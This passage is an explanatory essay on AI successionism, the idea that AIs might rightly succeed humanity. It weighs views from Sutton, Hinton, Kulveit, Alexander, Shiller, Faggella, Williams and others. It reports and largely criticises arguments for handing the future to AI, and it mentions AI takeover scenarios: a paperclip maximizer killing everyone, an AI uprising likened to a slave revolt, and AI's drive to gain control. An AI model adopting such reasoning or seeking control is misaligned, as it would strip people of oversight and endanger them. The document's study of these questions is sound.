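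Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

Patel's argument is stronger. People disagree about many values, but almost no one favors lying to everyone or killing them. More importantly, someone who builds a reinforcement-learning agent can't leave values out, because the agent needs a reward and somebody has to choose it. A child whose parents stand back still has human instincts and a human community, while an AI whose developer stands back is left with whatever the reward happens to encourage. Doubts about universal values are a good reason for developers to consult widely and avoid imposing one narrow creed, but they can't justify imposing values by accident.

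Sutton conceded that people teach children general principles, and added that change should be voluntary. He then predicted that children will go on developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. They surely will, and most parents put up with it, but they accept strange music and politics much more readily than violence. Sutton did not say where the limit lies for AI.

### Other lessons from parenthood

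The comparison can lead to very different conclusions, depending on what people think parents owe their children and how old they imagine the child to be. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that people who created an AI with a humanlike mind would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger. They would be responsible for its existence and much of its character, so their duties would resemble a parent's. Schwitzgebel and Garza also conclude that developers should avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear. On this view, parenthood gives people a reason to be careful about creating such beings, but it does not oblige them to hand over the planet, which human parents don't owe their children either.

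The physicist David Deutsch is closer to Sutton. *Silicon Children*, by 70yearswtf, summarizes him as arguing that making a machine with general intelligence is a matter of education, not coding, and that treating it like a program would amount to brainwashing, slavery and cruelty to children. If such machines are people, that is a strong argument against owning them. But it would make them fellow citizens, which would not give them the right to replace everyone else.

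Others compare AIs to children to argue for closer supervision. In remarks published by the White House, Melania Trump said that during AI's "primitive stage" people have a duty to treat it as they would their own children, "empowering, but with watchful guidance". The AI researcher De Kai's book *Raising AI* (2025) applies the idea to existing systems. Its distributor, Penguin Random House, describes the AIs behind YouTube, Reddit and Instagram as attention-seeking children who learn by imitating their users, and asks readers, "How's your parenting?" Trump and De Kai are thinking of young children, whom parents watch closely, while Sutton is thinking of grown ones. Since the comparison fits both equally well, it can't be used to decide when people should stop supervising AI.

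Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, reversed the roles in August 2025, comparing AI to a mother and humanity to her baby. He proposed that technology companies give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its drive to get more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He chose this comparison because he could think of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night because evolution has made her care about it.

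Hinton at least addresses the difference in power, which Sutton's comparison obscures. A parent starts out far more capable than the child, but humans would be far less capable than a superintelligence. Nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into a machine, though. When asked about Hinton's idea on a University of Chicago podcast, Dana Suskind, who studies early childhood, said that AI can already simulate empathy. Simulated care might not protect humans once the AI had something to gain by dropping it. A baby also has limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed it, but she decides where they live. If Hinton's plan worked, humans would survive and perhaps be happy, but AIs would make most of the big decisions. Many people would call that succession too. Babies also grow up and become independent of their mothers, but humans might always depend on the AIs.

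### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit thinks the comparison spreads for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. Most people working on AI know the argument that minds far more powerful than ours might escape our control, yet they are building such minds and, like almost everyone, want to see themselves as good. Kulveit calls this conflict the builder's dilemma. Builders also face sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, and fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. They have learned from the last few centuries that technical progress usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that it might end everything.

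According to Kulveit, people in this position will find a story attractive if it makes them heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future. Such a story can emerge without anyone designing it, because people recombine existing ideas and repeat the ones that relieve the tension. He lists "AIs as our children" among the available ideas, along with contempt for humanity, the charge of speciesism and claims of inevitability. The idea would suit a builder because it lets someone who feared that he was endangering his family think of himself as a proud father.

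The account is plausible, but Kulveit supports it only with quotations, not measurements. He says that successionism is a less common way to relieve the guilt than telling oneself that the good guys should build AI first, or that the risk is not so high. The account also cannot explain where the comparison came from, since Moravec published *Mind Children* when nobody was close to building a superintelligence and there was much less guilt to relieve.

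In an appendix, Kulveit argues against successionism partly on the grounds that most humans want their own children to inherit the future. He cites no poll, but he is very likely right. So even if AIs were humanity's children, they would not be its only children, and people would be asked to pass over the heirs they already have. Kulveit adds that since most people would not agree to this, the main ways to bring it about are force and trickery. Scott Alexander also considers replacement acceptable only if it does not happen by force.

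Some successionists treat parents' love for their children as a bias, which is awkward when people are also asked to love AIs as a parent would. Jaron Lanier wrote in a New Yorker essay that he had been hearing a "crazy" idea at AI conferences, that having children makes people excessively committed to the human species. He told the Journal that AI researchers regularly say such things at dinners and parties. In a passage reprinted by Slashdot, he described the attitude behind this talk as the view that favoring people over AI is the symptom of a "mind virus".

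Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to Kulveit's method. He agreed that such forces are powerful and underrated, but thought it bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. He pointed out that one could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. He would have preferred three separate pieces: a neutral one on how clusters of ideas spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its appeal. Kulveit replied that readers get lost without a concrete case, but conceded that he could have used several. He said he had similar concerns about how ideas about AI doom spread, and had notes for an essay on the subject.

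Ngo is right about the order. A comforting belief can be true, so feeling better after reading Moravec doesn't make an AI builder wrong. Kulveit's account is more useful as advice to builders, who can ask whether they would find the comparison as convincing if someone else were building the AI.

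## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice, and which successors would be acceptable

Successionists can make their case without claiming that AIs are our children. They can argue that a being's origin and body are irrelevant, and that what matters is whether it can feel, think and care about things. On this view, anyone who still prefers humans is a speciesist, as Page called Musk. The philosopher Peter Singer uses the same charge to defend animals, arguing that people should give similar interests similar weight. Applied to AIs, this principle would forbid tormenting a conscious machine for fun, but it would not entitle the machine to take anyone's place, just as racial equality does not entitle one race to replace another. To justify replacement, a successionist must also claim that AIs would be better than humans and that the better should take over from the worse.

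### Alexander's two futures

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander starts from the quarrel between Page and Musk. He had thought an unbridgeable difference in values separated the two camps, but found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side.

In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs are much like humans, only smarter, and have hopes we would recognize. They live peacefully alongside people for a while, and some merge with them. Then the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics and make art that we could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. Humans stay on Earth or die out, and their successors remember them fondly. In the pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious and has no interest in art or philosophy.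 It even destroys the records of human history to use their atoms. Alexander expects something between the two.

Alexander's first requirement for an acceptable successor is consciousness, since losing it from the universe forever might be a total loss. Consciousness may accompany any intelligence able to outcompete us, or only a few kinds. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. This is weak evidence that AIs lack consciousness, because brain waves may be only one way of producing it, or a side effect of it. But the requirement itself is hard to reject. If an AI has no experiences, it probably has no interests to neglect, so preferring humans to it would not be speciesist.

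Alexander would also accept successors more readily if they were distinct individuals. Millions of instances of GPT already exist, but a group of them working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He doesn't explain why individuality matters. One reason might be that individuals can disagree with and restrain one another, which a single mind spread across a galaxy could not do.

His other concern is whether AI successors would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. But music may be an accident of how the human brain is built, and much art may come from a wish to impress other people. An AI that developers had ruthlessly optimized for one goal might have neither music nor art.

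Some people, including Altman, hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. He argues that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea, and that a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand. A real merger would rewire so much of the brain that the result might not be the same person. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with an engine could beat an engine playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for cyborgs to end before mergers become possible.

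He overstates his case when he says humans have never merged with their tools, since people have pacemakers and cochlear implants. The chess example is better, but it only concerns who would win a contest. Someone might want a better memory without caring whether it let them compete with an AI. Merging could still be worthwhile for that person, but it would not keep humans in charge.

### The alien fleet

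Even if AIs met all these conditions, Alexander would feel some resistance. He imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should use a microbe or a computer virus against them if it could defeat them. He thinks calling it speciesism to defend ourselves would be very strange, just like calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

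The example of aliens who plan to exterminate us does not show that people are entitled to prefer their own species, because people would also fight off human invaders who came to kill them. Alexander himself bases his answer on rights to life, liberty and property. He thinks such aliens are not as superior as they believe, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace us by force.

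AIs also differ from the invaders because humans would make them. Deciding not to build an AI wrongs nobody, since the AI doesn't exist yet, so refusing to create a successor is much easier to justify than destroying a fleet of conscious beings. Once the AI exists, however, the fact that humans made it may strengthen its case. If its makers gave it feelings and then enslaved it, an uprising would resemble a slave revolt more than an invasion, and the rights that Alexander invokes would count in the AI's favor too.

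Even if force were banned, humans could still die out or lose most of what they own. In Alexander's own optimistic story, humans may die out without anyone being killed or robbed, because sexbots are more fun than real relationships. People might also sell their land and companies to AIs, one fair bargain at a time, until they owned almost nothing, though none of them had agreed to that result. Sutton's principle that change should be voluntary also allows these outcomes if it covers only individual choices. Making the overall result voluntary would require some way for people to decide on it together while they could still change course.

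Alexander concludes that the kind of AI he would be comfortable ceding the future to will not appear by default. Making a successor to be proud of takes the same work as making one that people can trust with humanity's fate, and he wants people to do that work instead of assuming they will like whatever AI they get. According to Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Alexander has since written that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. That is control successionism with a very demanding condition, and nobody knows how to check whether an AI meets it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the companies building AI have a better plan than handing over control. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

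### Shiller's case for replacement

Alexander asks when replacement would be tolerable. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that replacement would be good, without relying on claims that it is inevitable or that the universe has a purpose.

He begins by assuming that people will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the ability to fall in love, feel joy and write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings. Evolution favored traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, we age, chase desires we cannot satisfy, and are often cruel to one another. Artificial creatures could be wise, caring and permanently healthy.

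Shiller adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause addresses a well-known puzzle. A policy that warms the climate also affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed without the policy, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. Most people still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future beings are, whoever they turn out to be. He argues that if this is a reason not to lower their well-being, it is also a reason to raise it.

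Shiller argues that resources are scarce, and that the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives. Once such creatures are possible, and use resources more efficiently than we do, he thinks people should bring about humanity's extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but does not say that people would be obliged to do it, or that anyone should stop them having children.

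Shiller considers three objections to replacing humans with artificial beings. The first is that imperfection gives life its depth. He replies that designers could include as much imperfection as is good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks this would be harder than designing new beings, and that improved humans would still need a great deal of farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could add more, and that a few small human communities could remain.

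The assumption that failings are easy to leave out now looks doubtful, since developers train AI systems rather than specify their characters part by part. Shiller could reply that his thesis applies only once people have learned to do better. His requirement that we lose comparatively little is a more lasting problem. He mainly considers whether the last humans would be comfortable, but many people want their families, languages and traditions to continue. For them, the end of humanity would be a very large loss even if nobody suffered.

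Shiller's reasoning also has an awkward consequence among humans. If one nation turned land and energy into well-being more efficiently than its neighbor, it would seem good for the neighbor to have fewer and fewer children and leave its territory to the happier nation. Most people would find this repugnant, even if every birth were left to the parents' choice. Shiller wants readers to set aside biases in favor of their own race or species, but his argument can justify a kind of contempt for whole groups that opponents of racism also reject. He accepts a further implication in a footnote, where he calls it about equally plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures.

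### Faggella's worthy successor, and what "better" means

Faggella values what he calls "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively glosses as "the spark of life". Shapiro, who once held similar views, reports that Faggella believes humans have a moral duty to create a superior species with more potentia and then step aside. Faggella thinks a worthy successor would far exceed us in capability and intelligence, but it would also have to be conscious and able to keep extending its own powers, so Alexander's paperclip maker would not qualify. In his interview series, he asks guests how to define such a being. One of them, the futurist John Smart, argues that intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to digital minds, according to The Trajectory's *John Smart*.

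Faggella compares humans with horseshoe crabs. If the crabs had somehow stopped evolution to stay on top, there would have been no music or mathematics, and few people would prefer that. By the same reasoning, humans who insist on ruling forever might prevent things they cannot imagine. This is a good argument against assuming that human life is the best there could be, but a poor one for stepping aside, because we judge the crabs' sacrifice as the species that gained from it. The crabs also survived, but their life under a more capable species is a discouraging example, since people now catch them in large numbers and draw their blood to test medicines.

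Potentia also has to mean something definite if people are to give up the world for it. Those who share Faggella's outlook often say that the universe should contain more complexity, but critics have pointed out that random noise is highly complex by one standard measure. This measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A long string of repeated zeros scores low because a short program can print it. A random string scores highest because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. A library of random letters would therefore be more complex than any real library of the same size.

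Physics offers no better definition of value. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is greatest when everything has dispersed into a uniform gas. Its opposite, negentropy, would be greatest in a universe frozen at absolute zero. Defining value as "intelligence" avoids such results only because there is no agreed formula for intelligence that someone could maximize.

The same critics tell a story about a man who is enjoying a walk in a forest when a stranger offers him a "forestier" one. The man says he likes real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and shelter insects. The stranger promises plastic plants that do all of this and more, and calls his attachment to the real ones backward. The critics use the story to argue that people cannot list everything they value about a forest, let alone about love or happiness, so a replacement could match the whole list and still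 lack what mattered to them.

Readers replied that the story is persuasive because the replacement is plastic. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and a fungus has all but wiped out the American chestnut, so today's forests are hardly the best possible. One reader described a much better one, with climbable trees as tall as redwoods, glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. That forest sounds wonderful, and it shows that attachment to what exists should not rule out improvement. But the same reader wanted it to replace only some poorer forests, because variety is valuable too. In this reply, people who love forests also get to judge the replacement, whereas a successionist asks humans to accept a world in which no human will be left to judge.

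Not every successionist wants to maximize a quantity, either. Readers also raised the possibility that a person might come to know a compassionate, poetic AI so well that they would rather leave it as their successor than have children. They could feel this way without a theory of complexity, and it would be strange to forbid it. As with adoption, though, they would be choosing only for their own family.

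In *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, Samuel answers successionism with pluralist humanism. Pluralists think there are many good ways to live and no single scale that ranks them all. If they are right, an AI could be kinder than humans and far better at mathematics, and there would still be no overall score by which it deserved to replace them.

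### Williams's defense of partiality

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), goes further and questions the point of view from which anyone could compare species. He thinks that humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, whereas most Renaissance thinkers believed that humans mattered to it, either as its finest creatures or as sinners in God's care. On Williams's view, people who favor humans need not claim that humans are more important absolutely, only that they are "more important to us". When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help simply because they are human, without first asking how rational they are.

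Singer would replace this concern for humans with concern for features such as self-awareness, rationality and the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why these features should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again relies on the idea of cosmic importance.

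That last step needs more support. College of Charleston teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, object that people can also judge suffering to be bad from a human point of view. A critic of speciesism therefore needs no cosmic ranking of importance, just as Williams needs none. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but claims only that the critic's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's. That is enough to make partiality towards humans respectable, but it does not show how much weight that partiality should have.

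Williams also imagines aliens, but his are more like the AIs that successionists hope for. They are benevolent and reasonable, and have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our culture. Williams then supposes that, after careful study, they conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. People who trust only impartial principles might have to agree, but Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

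Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find removing humanity to be the only way to prevent much greater misery, but he held that in such a case people should overrule their tribal instincts. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu likewise wrote that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Both answers are consistent, but they assume that what is right does not depend at all on who "we" are, which is the point in dispute.

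Nina Panickssery's defense in *Why I am not a successionist* is more personal. She prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities, and she would not let anyone replace her family with smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not claim that only biological humans can have moral value. The comparison to family works well for humans now alive, but it is less persuasive for people 10,000 years from now, because nobody knows them. Some people in this debate say they feel no closer to those distant humans than to a civilization of AIs.

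### Whether the same reasoning excuses racism

A racist could use the same defense and say that white people matter more to him, without claiming any cosmic ranking. Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, few thought "he's black" was reason enough, so they invented false claims about intelligence or character. Concern for humans as humans does not rely on such inventions. Savulescu objects that this difference is only historical, since a racist could favor his race without giving excuses. Williams admits that the difference does not rule out that favoring humans is a prejudice.

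Williams also replies that animals cannot take part in the argument. The only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks of people of color in that way is already prejudiced. This reply works for animals but may fail for AIs, which can already produce arguments and might one day mean them. Williams accepts that it fails for his aliens, saying that a human who thought the only question was how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

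The best answer is to separate favoring one's own from wronging others. Parents may spend their savings on their own child, but they may not take another child's kidney to save their own. Partiality towards humans can justify declining to build a successor, or keeping enough of the world for people to live in, but it can't justify cruelty to a conscious AI.

This does not fully answer a racist who says he wishes nobody harm and only wants his race to continue. His wish is wrong because it treats a superficial difference as a deep one. People of different races can marry, raise children together and share everything that makes a human life, so nothing of comparable importance is lost when they mix. He also usually wants to keep out or hold down people who already exist. Humans and AIs may differ much more deeply, perhaps even in whether they feel anything, and an AI that nobody has built has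 no claim to be let in.

The answer gets weaker as AIs become more like us. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. He thinks hardly anyone would mind, and concludes that species cannot be what matters. Grau replies that we would still count these people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry or genes. If Grau is right, people might one day regard some AIs as fellow humans in this wider sense. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to include those AIs, but not to let them replace us.

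Some opponents of successionism say that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that humans are the best possible beings. Readers objected that AIs could use the same argument to claim the whole universe, and that founders of AI companies could use it to defend their business. But a right to defend what one has does not include taking what belongs to others. It would protect an AI from arbitrary destruction and humans from the AI, and it would not allow a founder to endanger everyone else. The objection is more serious if AIs acquire most of the world's wealth through fair dealing, because the same right would then protect their property from us.
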